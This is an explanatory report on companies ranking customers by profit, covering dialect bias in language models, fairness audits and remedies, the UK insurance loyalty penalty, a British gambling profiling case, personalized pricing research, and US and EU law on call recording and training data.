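A company that uses a language model to label customers' messages also adopts the model's associations with different ways of writing. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with a method adapted from linguistics. They gave each model the same statement in African American English (with phrases like "they be feelin too real") and in standard American English ("they feel too real"), then asked what the speaker was like, without mentioning race.

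The models associated African American English with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". On average, these associations were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since their surveys began in 1933. The models also matched the speakers with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder trial, sentenced them to death more often. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave entirely positive answers when the researchers asked them directly about African Americans. A company that tested its software only by mentioning race explicitly would therefore have missed the bias against speakers of the dialect.

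Some of the measured effect may come from the test material. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) examined the paired tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, and found that the crowd workers who "translated" the originals into standard English often made them more formal or removed swear words. In over 10% of the tweets containing common swear words, the original had more of them than its translation, so a model might react to the swearing rather than the dialect. These changes probably don't explain the whole result, because Hofmann and colleagues also tested individual features of the dialect, such as "finna" for "going to", and each evoked the stereotypes.

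More recent tests find smaller effects. Abdullah and Orji presented 260 statements in four varieties of English to ten models with public weights, and measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with particular words. When the speaker was a prospective tenant, the models were about 3% more likely to use a negative word for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard English, and about 20% less likely to use a positive one such as "reliable". When the speaker was a prospective neighbor, they were about 24% more likely to use a negative word. These gaps were only modestly larger than the gaps from trivial changes, such as whether the person liked red or blue.

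For Nigerian Pidgin, the models raised the probability of some pairs of opposites, such as "loud" and "quiet", which both became about 40% more likely in descriptions of a prospective roommate. This looks more like confusion than a consistent stereotype. The study also took its African American English from the tweets that Harvey and colleagues criticized, and it measured the probabilities of words rather than decisions.

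The problem persists partly because language models are trained on very little African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics*, a 2026 paper on dialect cues and stated identity, reports that the dialect makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, tend to score mainstream English higher.

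A model that rates customers as "likely to pay" or "difficult" for a value score may base those ratings partly on dialect. The company would then store the rating as an ordinary fact about the customer. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, and the models that companies use in late 2026 may behave differently from those in either study.

### Audits of customer service and value models

Harvey and colleagues did test a live customer service product, putting 720 versions of shoppers' questions to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, through the company's mobile app. The questions were in standard American English and five other dialects, including African American, Indian and Appalachian English, with varying punctuation and typing errors. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in the other dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. On a product page, Rufus gave the care instructions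 when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" but offered links to different jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?"

This is a quality-of-service harm, meaning that a system works less well for some people. It can happen without any ranking, but it could also affect one, because a customer who gets a useless answer may have to phone the company, and the call counts as a cost of serving them. An allocation harm occurs when a system withholds something from a group. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies both terms to marketing and uses "disparate promotion" for offers that reach different groups at different rates.

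Work on retention models mostly describes the risk of such harms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) considers a phone company whose model uses facts such as whether a customer is a senior citizen or has dependents. If the model underestimates how likely older customers are to leave, they will get fewer retention offers, though nobody decided to exclude them. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) also uses retention campaigns as an example of how unequal scores can lead to unfair allocation of resources.

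Contact centers have tested some of their AI for bias against their employees. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests language models that grade how well agents handle calls. It changes one detail in a transcript, such as an agent's name from John to Sathya, and checks whether the grade changes. A company could test its customer value score the same way, by changing customers' names and dialects.

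No public audit appears to have compared a working customer value score's results by race, sex or disability. The Instacart price test did compare such groups, but those prices don't seem to have depended on a score. The claim that value scores disadvantage protected groups therefore rests on analogy with health care, lending and language models. The analogy is good enough to justify checking, because value scores use similar inputs and take their targets from similar records. But it can't show that any particular company's score disadvantages a protected group, or how large the disadvantage is.

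### What companies can do about it

In the language example, the company could change the target by counting every call at the standard cost of $30. Measured profit would then be $70 for every customer, and the two groups would tie. But the score would no longer match the accounts. A company that spent up to $70 a year to keep a B customer could lose as much as $40 on that customer until it fixed its staffing. It could avoid this by keeping two figures, one for budgeting and another for deciding who gets good service.

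Auditing outcomes by group reduces profit less but requires data that many companies don't have. A shop rarely knows its customers' race. It can ask them, but many will decline, or it can guess from names and addresses, which introduces errors and is itself a prediction that people may not want. In small groups, unequal treatment is also hard to distinguish from chance. If group B had only 20 members, about six would get priority service under equal treatment, but three or fewer would get it by chance about one time in ten.

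An auditor also has to decide what counts as equal. Statistical parity requires the same selection rate in each group, while equalized odds requires the same error rates. Even a perfectly accurate score can meet one standard and violate the other. If the 300 customers selected in the priority service example really are the most profitable, the model makes no errors in either group and so satisfies equalized odds, but its selection rates of 34% and 14% violate statistical parity.

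US lenders have the longest experience with such audits. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Every interviewee at an institution subject to fair-lending law described a dedicated team that checked for discrimination. Some institutions sort a model's inputs into red (forbidden), yellow (needs further analysis) and green (clearly related to credit). Models used to decide who gets a loan, or at what price, are also tested for disparate impact.

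Black and colleagues found that lenders do most of this work because examiners visit and ask to see it, and that such practices are largely absent in other industries. A retailer's value score may never get a comparable review. Even a bank's score for routing calls might get a lighter review, since lenders test the models they consider riskiest most thoroughly.

The third remedy is to adjust the targeting itself. The crudest way is to select the top 30% of each group, which in the priority service example means 240 A customers and 60 B customers. That moves priority from 32 A customers to 32 B customers. If each swap costs the company $5 in expected profit, the total is $160. But a separate cutoff for each group treats people differently because of their group, which can be unlawful.

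Ascarza and Israeli's method, BEAT, avoids separate cutoffs. It adapts a technique that uses many decision trees to find which customers respond best to an offer such as a discount. Normally, each tree splits customers wherever their responses differ most. BEAT penalizes splits that also separate the protected groups, so the model relies on differences in behavior that have little to do with group membership. The company needs to know customers' protected traits to train the trees, but the finished trees don't use them. Ascarza and Israeli tested the method in simulations and in an online experiment with 3,146 participants.

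A company that uses BEAT loses the profit it could have made from the patterns the method ignores, and this loss grows as more of the difference in profit is linked to the group. In the language example, all of the difference is linked to the group, so the company would have no basis for ranking A customers above B customers. Both groups would get priority at about the same rate, but a B customer who reached an agent sooner would still reach one who didn't speak their language.

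Equal targeting can also have unequal results. If a company sent an English-only discount offer to the same share of both groups, fewer B customers would use it. *Responsible Uplift Modeling* (Idan and Li, 2025) addresses fairness in models that predict how much an offer will change a customer's behavior. A company using such a model has to check who benefited from the offer as well as who received it.

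### Profit as a business reason

Companies can object that profit is a legitimate reason to treat customers differently, whatever the effect on each group. A company that answers its most profitable customers first isn't judging them by race. If it had to spend more on customers who bring in less profit, it might stop trying to attract customers from group B, because it could expect to lose money on each of them.

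This argument is good when customers cause the cost, for example by returning half of what they buy. It is much weaker when the company's own choices cause the cost, as in the language example, where a group scores lower because of a gap in the staff's skills.

Bartlett and colleagues interpret US fair-lending law as allowing lenders to charge minority borrowers more only on the basis of creditworthiness. Under this interpretation, a lender may charge more to people who don't compare offers, but not if minority borrowers end up paying more as a result. Most companies that use value scores aren't lenders, and whether similar limits apply to them is a separate legal question.

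Even where profit is a valid reason to rank customers, it doesn't justify every ranking. Several models can often predict the same target about equally well while selecting different people. If a second model forecasts profit as accurately as the first but prioritizes 45 B customers instead of 28, the company loses nothing by switching. A company that has never looked for such a model can't claim that its profits depend on the gap between groups. Some lenders do look for alternatives, though Black and colleagues found that their methods vary widely.

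These remedies do little for people who are poor but not in a protected group. Lerman (2013), in *Big Data and Its Exclusions*, contrasts a Manhattan professional, whose cards and phone record nearly everything she does, with a part-time restaurant worker in Camden, New Jersey, who pays in cash and has no phone. Paying in cash makes him hard for a shop to rank, but he may also never get its promotions, because the shop undervalues customers whose purchases it can't see. US equal protection law does not treat the poor as a protected class, so an audit that compared only protected groups could miss him.

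## Neglect of low scorers and exploitation of high scorers

A ranking by profit can harm customers even if it treats every race, sex and age group alike. Customers near the bottom may get worse service and fewer offers, sometimes because of a mistake in their data. Customers near the top may be profitable because they don't compare prices, don't understand what they are paying for or can't stop buying.

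### What a low score costs

Most harms to low scorers are small, such as a longer wait on the phone or a fee the bank would have waived for somebody else. How much they matter depends on the situation. A 25-minute wait is a nuisance for someone asking about a bill, but it is worse for a traveler whose bank has just blocked their only card.

Low scorers also have trouble noticing that they are treated worse. Someone who waits 25 minutes will probably assume that the company is slow to answer everyone, and someone who isn't offered a discount sees no sign that others were. Customers normally punish bad service by leaving, but this threat has little effect on a company that expects to lose money by keeping them.

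### Wrong data and wrong predictions

A score can be wrong because the data behind it is false. A shop might blame one customer for another household member's returns, or a data broker might attach a previous tenant's debts to the current resident. Companies don't publish error rates for their value scores, so the closest evidence comes from the data they can buy.

Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?*, tested more than 90 groups of consumers that 19 data brokers had put together for advertisers, such as people of a certain age or with a certain interest. Using the brokers' profiles instead of picking people at random improved the chance of finding someone with the desired trait by between 0% and 77% on average, depending on the trait.

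Credit files also contain many errors, even though Americans have a legal right to see their files and dispute mistakes. In a study the FTC published in 2013, one in five people had an error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it. About 5% had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan or insurance. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer errors in files that consumers never see.

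A score can also be wrong when the data is accurate. A customer who spent little last year because they lost their job looks the same in a purchase log as one who lost interest in the shop. The first may return to their earlier spending within months, but the model can only give both the average forecast for people with that history.

Customers can't contest a score they don't know about, whatever rights the law gives them. An employee who sees only a letter or a colored light may not be able to help them either. The company has little reason to look for individual mistakes, because a ranking that misplaces 50,000 of a million customers can still be very profitable.

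### How a wrong score can confirm itself

Suppose two identical customers each bring in $100 a year and have an 80% chance of staying from one year to the next, so each is worth $367 by the formula for customer lifetime value (CLV). The company has to estimate these numbers from noisy data. One customer happened to order just after the company took its snapshot instead of just before, which is enough to put them in the low tier.

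The customer in the low tier now waits longer for answers and gets no offers. This poor service reduces their chance of staying to 60%. When the company next estimates their value, it gets $220, which seems to confirm that they belonged in the low tier. The other customer is still worth $367.

Checking the model's predictions against what happened won't reveal the mistake. If each tier had 1,000 customers like these, 200 in the high tier and 400 in the low tier would leave the company in the first year. An analyst would see that low scorers leave twice as often and conclude that the model works. Testing the model on customers held out of training doesn't help, because the company treated them according to their scores too.

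The company loses money in this example as well. To make up for the lower retention rate, the low tier would have to save the company about $67 per customer every year, which would raise the yearly margin to $167 and bring each customer's value back to $367. The company can check whether it is making this mistake by giving regular service to a random sample of low scorers. If 80% of them stay, the low-tier service was driving other low scorers away.

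This feedback loop is stronger the more the treatment changes customers' behavior. If there is only one cable company in town, poor service will hardly affect retention, so the low score won't become self-fulfilling, although the customer still gets poor service. The loop is strongest when the company refuses to deal with someone at all, since a shop that declines a customer's orders never learns whether they would have paid.

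### Insurers and the loyalty penalty

A high score can be bad for a customer too. Someone who never shops around is valuable because the company can charge them more without losing them.

In an invented example, an insurer earns £60 a year from each of two customers. One has a 95% chance of renewing each year and the other 60%, so with a discount rate of 10% they are worth £440 and £132. If the insurer raises both prices by £30, the loyal customer's chance of renewing falls only to 93%, while the other's falls to 20%. The loyal customer is then worth £582 and the other £110, so the insurer would earn most by raising only the loyal customer's price.

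British home and motor insurers charged customers who were unlikely to switch more each year, and did so on a large scale. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates them, calls this "price walking". It is also known as the loyalty penalty. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how most firms used complex and opaque techniques to identify the customers least likely to switch, then took this into account when setting prices. Some insurers also made leaving harder, for example by making customers phone to cancel an automatic renewal.

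Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices* reports the regulator's interim estimate that about six million customers were paying too much because they didn't shop around. They would have saved around £1.2 billion a year, or about £200 each, by paying the average premium for their risk.

Much of this profit came from customers who didn't know what was happening. According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study*, many of them mistakenly believed their renewal price was competitive. Chan and colleagues add that people who paid high premiums were less likely to understand insurance products or how renewing affected their price. A 2019 summary of the interim findings, published on the legal commentary site Mondaq, also links high prices to age, a strong preference for one brand and low sensitivity to price. There was some evidence that potentially vulnerable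 people paid more for home insurance, but not for motor insurance.

Customers often got cheap first-year deals by switching, but they had to search or haggle every year to keep their price down. Insurers also spent a lot on winning customers from one another.

Since January 1, 2022, the FCA has required home and motor insurers to charge renewing customers no more than they would charge an equivalent new customer. Chan and colleagues at the FCA compared average prices before and after the change.

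| Market | Renewing customers' price before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Home | £95.38 more than new customers | £49.17 more |
| Motor | £20.76 less than new customers | £109.19 less |

The remaining gap in home insurance does not prove that insurers are breaking the rule, because new and renewing customers can differ in other ways. The FCA investigated individual firms and generally found either technical pricing errors or an acceptable explanation.

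In motor insurance, renewing customers are much lower risks on average than new customers. Before the ban, they paid nearly as much, so they were overpaying for their risk. After the ban, at a time of high inflation, the average price rose by £111.14 for new customers and £22.71 for renewing customers.

Chan and colleagues also estimated what prices would have been without the ban, to separate its effect from inflation and other changes. They found that the ban lowered motor premiums by an average of £6.63 per policy, or roughly £186 million a year across 28 million policies. Their central estimate of the savings over ten years is £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion. It had predicted another £1.7 billion for home insurance, but the evaluation found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

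The ban therefore seems to have reduced the loyalty penalty without making insurance much cheaper overall. New customers now pay more of the cost, as expected if loyal customers had been subsidizing the discounts they used to get.

### A betting company and a "high-value" gambler

For a betting company, a customer who can't stop gambling can be very profitable until the money runs out. The British case *RTM v Bonne Terre* shows in unusual detail how one company profiled such a customer. RTM is the courts' pseudonym for a man who gambled with Sky Betting and Gaming and had overcome his problem by early 2019. He sued the company over its use of his data in the two years before that, alleging that its marketing had made him gamble and lose more.

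Sky Betting kept around 500 data points about each customer's behavior and updated them in real time, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court*, a news report on the first judgment. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* describes some of the models disclosed in evidence. One predicted how likely customers who bet on sports outside of matches were to also bet during them, which helped the marketing team find people receptive to encouragement. Others predicted whether bingo players would try side games, or flagged unusually active customers so the company could improve its offers to them.

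The company's modeling identified RTM as a "high-value" customer, and it marketed to him as one. Its system for suppressing marketing to customers at high risk of harm never flagged him. Computer Weekly quotes the judge's finding that a man of his modest means could not realistically have reached the financial triggers, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive high-value customers might also be those most at risk.

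A customer's value to the company is easy to confuse with harm to the customer because the same behavior can indicate both. Someone who deposits money more and more often looks like a better customer but may also be losing control. The company measures value in pounds, while harm depends on what the customer can afford. Losing £800 a month might be affordable for a surgeon but disastrous for a shop assistant, and a safety trigger set at £2,000 would flag neither of them.

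Sky Betting's models also covered people who had stopped gambling. Jordan News' *What a gambling app knows about you*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a customer whom the company's software labeled as someone to "win back". One model estimated that he would be worth about $1,500 if he started gambling again. He received an email promoting a chance to win more than $40,000 on slot machines after the marketing software flagged him as likely to open it.

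The High Court ruled for RTM on January 23, 2025. He had clicked the consent buttons for cookies and marketing, but the judge held that he had not consented freely enough because of his gambling problem. The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside on April 21, 2026, in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). The judges held that consent depends on outward facts, such as whether a customer ticked a box after getting clear information, and not on the customer's state of mind. They reasoned that a company can't know about every addiction, so it could otherwise never be sure that it had valid consent.

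They also rejected the finding that the profiling was necessarily unlawful. The company had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, and there was no evidence that it had used cookie data for the emails and calls that RTM complained about. However, none of the five grounds of appeal concerned the finding that the company had classed him as high-value.

The courts have not finally decided whether Sky Betting broke the law. RTM's separate claim that the company processed his data unfairly remains undecided. The Court of Appeal suggested that such a claim might succeed if a company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised a customer's ability to choose. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), the Supreme Court gave RTM permission for part of a further appeal on September 28, 2026.

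English courts have been reluctant to make betting companies responsible for their best customers' losses. Cooley's *Gaming Industry Does Not Owe General Duty of Care to Customers* describes the case of Lee Gibson, who lost about £1.5 million on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019. A team for VIP customers managed his account for much of that time. The High Court held that gambling companies have no general duty of care to prevent such harm.

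The court took a similar line in November 2026, when it dismissed a claim by the family of Luke Ashton, a gambler who died in 2021. Andrews (2026), writing for the chambers of two of the company's barristers, reports in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators' duty of care* that the judge emphasized how difficult it is to identify customers at risk. It is difficult because a company can calculate a customer's value from its own accounts but may never see their income or debts. But a company that can't tell its best customers from its most vulnerable ones has good reason to be careful about encouraging somebody to gamble just because they have a high score.

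### What happens when customers know about the score

Customers who know that a company is scoring them can change what they buy. The economists Alessandro Bonatti and Gonzalo Cisternas modeled this mathematically and summarized their model in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination* (2022), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Bonatti and Cisternas model a customer who buys from one company after another. Only the customer knows how much they are willing to pay, but this changes gradually, so past purchases help predict what they would pay now. Each company sets its price using a score that combines noisy signals of those purchases. The more persistent the score, the longer a big purchase continues to count. The model leaves out any benefits of collecting data, such as products that suit customers better, in order to isolate the harms.

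Customers who don't realize that their purchases affect the prices they are offered later always lose, and they lose more when the signals are more accurate. Combining their purchase history into a single score doesn't protect them, because the right score predicts their willingness to pay as well as the full history does.

Customers who realize that buying more raises their scores buy less to keep them down. This can work in their favor, because the seller has to lower its price. Suppose a customer would buy nothing at $20 and one more unit for every dollar off the price, and the seller has no costs. The seller earns the most by charging $10, and the customer buys 10 units. Their consumer surplus, which is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay, is $50. If the seller expects the customer to hold back four units at any price, its best price is $8. The customer then buys 8 units,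 and the surplus rises to $64.

The tactic works best for people who want to buy a lot. If the customer would have stopped buying at $5, holding back four units would reduce their surplus by $1. Even keen buyers may lose later, when other companies see the score and charge them more.

When customers hold back, their purchases also become less informative, so companies earn less from the score. Bonatti and Cisternas find that companies can recover some of the lost profit by committing to a score that gives too much weight to old purchases. Such a score is a worse guide to what a customer would pay today, so prices react less to it at first, and customers have less reason to hide what they want.

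All of this changes if the score is hidden. Customers who can see their score can recognize and reject a price that is higher than the score justifies. If they can't see it, they have to guess it from the price. They take a high price as a sign that companies think they will pay a lot, and that prices will probably stay high. They then expect to buy little in the future, so they have less to gain from getting prices down and react less to a high price today. Companies take advantage by making prices depend more strongly on the score.

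As a result, customers who know that hidden scores exist can end up worse off than those who don't. Telling people that companies score them may therefore harm them unless they can also see their scores. This theoretical result concerns prices and assumes that the customer deals with one seller at a time. If a high score brings better service instead, as in an airline's frequent-flier program, customers who know about it have a reason to buy more.

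### A field experiment on personalized prices

The best-known field evidence on who gains from personalized pricing is in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra. They worked with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges businesses a monthly fee to advertise jobs. They first offered new customers random prices. They used the results to train a machine-learning model to estimate how sensitive different kinds of businesses were to price, based on information each business gave when it registered. They then tested the model's personalized prices on other new customers.

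ZipRecruiter had been charging much less than the most profitable single price. Switching to that price would have raised its expected profit by 55%, and personalized prices would have raised it by another 19%, for a total gain of 86% (the gains compound, and the figures are rounded). Total consumer surplus was lower with personalized prices than with the best single price, but more than 60% of customers were better off because they paid less.

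Personalized pricing can benefit most customers and still leave customers as a whole worse off. Suppose ten businesses each pay $100, and the seller then starts charging six of them $90 and the other four $130. The six save a total of $60, but the four pay a total of $120 more. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on who the four are. Dubé and Misra show that a welfare measure that gives extra weight to equality can rise even when total consumer surplus falls.

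The 60% figure is relative to a single price well above what ZipRecruiter had been charging, so a business counted as paying less could still have paid more than before the experiment. The customers were businesses, which may compare prices more carefully than households do.

### Who gains from a ranking

Companies usually replace uniform treatment with a ranking because they expect more profit. Which customers gain depends on how the company uses the ranking. Personalized prices favor people who wouldn't buy at a uniform price, at the expense of those willing to pay more. Service tiering tends to favor big spenders. In a phone queue, they gain at the expense of other callers, who wait longer when agents answer big spenders first.

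Competition can pass some of the profit on to customers, though often not the ones it came from. British insurers used the money they made from loyal customers to attract new ones with low prices. Someone who switched insurers every year could be better off under price walking, the practice of raising prices at each renewal, than after it was banned.

Personalized prices can help poorer people if they are the ones who refuse to pay high prices. This is the best argument for personalized pricing, but it assumes that people who accept a high price can afford it. In insurance, many customers accepted high prices because they didn't know cheaper ones were available. The same pricing method can therefore charge rich customers more in one market and uninformed customers more in another, and a company may not be able to tell from its sales data which it is doing.

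### Is it wrong to rank customers by profit?

A rule that companies should never treat people according to how profitable they are would forbid many practices that almost nobody minds, although some of the practices described here look bad enough to suggest such a rule.

A café that gives regulars every tenth coffee free rewards its most profitable customers. A tourist who visits once gets nothing but has no real complaint, since the rule is printed on the card and applies to everyone.

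Student discounts are closer to personalized pricing. A cinema offers them because many students wouldn't come at full price, so it makes more money by charging them less. A 40-year-old on a low income can reasonably ask why they pay more than a student with rich parents. Still, the cinema posts both prices at the entrance, and the 40-year-old can decide whether the film is worth the full price.

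Barring a customer is harsher than neglecting them. Suppose a clothing shop bars an unprofitable customer who bought 40 dresses, wore each once and returned them all. This seems fair, because the customer caused the cost and could have stopped, and other shoppers would otherwise have to pay for it. It would be unfair if the shop had confused two customers with the same name, or if the customer had returned the dresses because the shop's size labels were wrong.

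Since these cases seem acceptable, the objection to price walking has to be about something other than profit. One difference is that price walking depends on customers not knowing about it. A cinema can explain its student discount to everyone and still make money from it. If an insurer told its loyal customers that they were paying £200 extra because it expected them not to compare prices, many would start comparing them.

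That test doesn't work for gambling. The High Court judge accepted that RTM wanted the marketing and perhaps craved it, so an honest explanation of why he was getting it might not have put him off. The objection in his case is that the company made money from behavior he couldn't control. A defender can reply that adults are free to spend their money unwisely, and that any wine merchant who writes to its best customers will reach some alcoholics. That reply is reasonable for a merchant who can't tell which customers are alcoholics, but weaker for a company that tracks every bet and uses the data to work out what will make each customer bet more.

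The harm also depends on what the customer loses. Closing someone's bank account can make it hard for them to receive their wages, which is more serious than a clothing shop turning them away and leaving them to buy a dress elsewhere.

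## The law on recording messages and scoring people

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have no general law against ranking customers by profit, but they regulate some of the steps involved, such as recording customers' messages, using data about identifiable people, letting software make important decisions and selling reports on consumers. Removing names from the messages makes a large difference under some of these rules but none under others.

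### Wiretap law

The federal Wiretap Act generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant agrees. A company is a participant in its customers' calls, so its own agreement is usually enough.

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires everyone's consent before an outsider taps a phone line or reads messages in transit (Section 631), or before anyone records a confidential conversation (Section 632) or certain mobile and cordless calls (Section 632.7). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis of a bill to amend the act, explains that people can sue even if they suffered no loss. They can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, so a company that illegally recorded one call from each of 10,000 people could owe $50 million.

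A company that records its own calls can comply with the law by telling callers at the start. The law is less clear when a vendor's software also monitors the calls. Under the extension test, the vendor is an outsider only if it uses the calls for its own purposes. Otherwise it is an extension of the company, like a tape recorder. Under the capability test, the vendor is an outsider if it could use the calls for its own purposes, even if it doesn't.

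### Ambriz v. Google and later suits

The best-known case about this is *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Misael Ambriz sued Google over a call to Verizon's customer service. The case concerned Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which answers calls as a "virtual agent", transcribes conversations in real time and suggests replies to human agents. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim because Section 631 exempts phone companies and their agents when they act to operate the companies' services. Ambriz argued that the exemption covered only wiretapping necessary for those services, but Lin found no such limit in the law.

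The plaintiffs amended the complaint, and in February 2025 the court let the case proceed. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), the court adopted the capability test and found Google plausibly met it, because Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the client agreed. The court also let Ambriz's claim about the Verizon call proceed under Section 637.5, which protects subscribers of cable and satellite television companies from eavesdropping in their homes.

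In June 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss a third amended complaint. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports Google's argument that clients such as Home Depot and Uber had told callers that outside providers would use the recordings. The rulings so far have decided only whether the claims could proceed, not whether Google broke the law.

Other courts have let such suits go ahead. A customer who ordered a pizza from Domino's by phone sued ConverseNow, whose software handled the call. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the judge found that ConverseNow was plausibly an outsider because it allegedly used callers' data to improve its own product. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) discusses a November 2025 ruling against Invoca, whose software allegedly spotted phrases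 and detected sentiment in customers' calls. A company could use the same functions to build a value score.

Federal claims have been less successful. In January 2026, an Illinois court dismissed a suit over RingCentral's analysis of calls to dental clinics. The Wiretap Act exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the court considered real-time transcription and analysis essential to an "AI-powered" phone service.

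Plaintiffs in federal court also need standing, which requires a concrete injury. In August 2025, the federal appeals court that covers California held in *Popa v. Microsoft* that a woman lacked standing to sue over Microsoft software that had recorded her movements on a website, because she had identified nothing embarrassing or private in the recording. Aiello argues in *The Collapse of Capability Theory* that this may undermine the capability test, since a company can be able to misuse data without harming anyone. But a customer service call can contain much more private information than a record of clicks and scrolling. In the RingCentral case, the court accepted that secret listening was an injury, though it dismissed the claim for other reasons.

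### Anonymized training data and consent

Removing names afterward does not make an illegal recording legal. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit against Granola, an AI notetaker that transcribes meetings without appearing as a participant. The complaint alleges that Granola trains its models on anonymized meeting data by default on some plans. Only Granola's customers can opt out, not the other people in their meetings.

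A caller to the restaurant chain Chipotle heard that her call "will be recorded", but she alleges in a suit against SoundHound that nobody told her an outside AI company would receive her words and use them to improve its models. If courts accept this argument, the usual recording notice won't be enough for a company whose vendor trains on its calls.

The California legislature considered exempting anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from the relevant parts of CIPA, which would have ended most such suits, but the committee found this too broad. The version that became law on September 30, 2026, printed in full in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), does not affect suits over recorded calls. It only stops individuals from suing private companies over "pen registers" on websites and apps, which are tools that log who is communicating but not the content. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For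 More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reports that the governor urged lawmakers to restrict more claims over website tracking.

Wiretap law therefore gives customers some control over who listens to their calls, but little over what a company does with a lawful recording. It also gives them little control over how a company uses their emails, because a company that opens an email addressed to it isn't intercepting anything.

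### Purpose limitation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies can do with messages they obtained lawfully. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the customer's interests don't override. It also has to tell customers its purposes when it collects the data. Under the principle of purpose limitation, it can't later use the data for a purpose incompatible with those. UK law contains the same principle.

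Suppose a customer emails a phone company to dispute a bill, and the company later wants to use the email to train a value model. If the company never told the customer about this purpose, it normally has to consider how closely the new use relates to the old one, how sensitive the email is, what the consequences could be for the customer, and whether safeguards such as pseudonyms are in place. Using the email to find billing errors would be easy to defend, but using it to learn which customers to serve more slowly would be much harder, because the customer wouldn't expect this and could get worse service as a result. If the email mentions an illness, the company will usually need explicit consent as well.

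The GDPR presumes that statistical uses of data are compatible with the original purpose if there are suitable safeguards. Recital 162, in the regulation's preamble, describes statistical results as aggregate data that nobody uses to support decisions about particular people. A company trains a value model to make such decisions, so it would struggle to argue that the training is a statistical use.

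### When training data is personal data

The GDPR applies only to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable through an account number or a cookie as well as a name. Whether they are identifiable depends on all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The regulation does not cover truly anonymous information.

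A chat log marked with an account number is therefore personal data for a company that can look up the account. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed the position of a vendor that can't look it up in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, considered whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular after it collapsed. The board collected their comments and sent some to the consulting firm Deloitte, marked with codes that only the board could match to names.

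eucrim, a European law journal, summarizes the main holdings. The comments were personal data because they expressed their authors' opinions. They could still be personal data for the board even if Deloitte couldn't identify anyone. The board also had to tell people about the transfer, because this duty depended on the board's position when it collected the comments and not on what Deloitte could do with them.

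The court rejected the view that pseudonymized data is personal data for everyone who holds it. Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, welcomed this as helpful for training AI models. The GDPR may not apply to a vendor that receives pseudonymized messages and has no realistic way to identify the writers. However, it is becoming harder to show that the writers of ordinary prose can't be identified. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified forum users from their posts for a few dollars each, and a customer's complaint may contain just as many clues.

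### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would have written into the GDPR that information isn't personal data for an organization that can't identify the person it's about, even if someone else can.

The EU's member states rejected that change when they agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymization. The EU's data protection authorities had warned that the Commission's wording would greatly narrow the concept of personal data. The campaign group noyb still objects to other parts of the member states' text, and says in *AI* (2026) that it creates "massive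 loopholes for AI".

None of this is law yet. The EU institutions can't begin negotiations until the European Parliament has agreed its position. On November 17, the *Digitaler Omnibus* topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

### Models and scores as personal data

A trained model can be anonymous even if its training data was not. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, set out a test for this in Opinion 28/2024. Under this test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, considering any means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to decide this case by case.

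A churn model that consists of one weight for each of a few thousand common words would probably pass. A large language model trained further on raw chat logs might not, because it could reproduce a customer's address.

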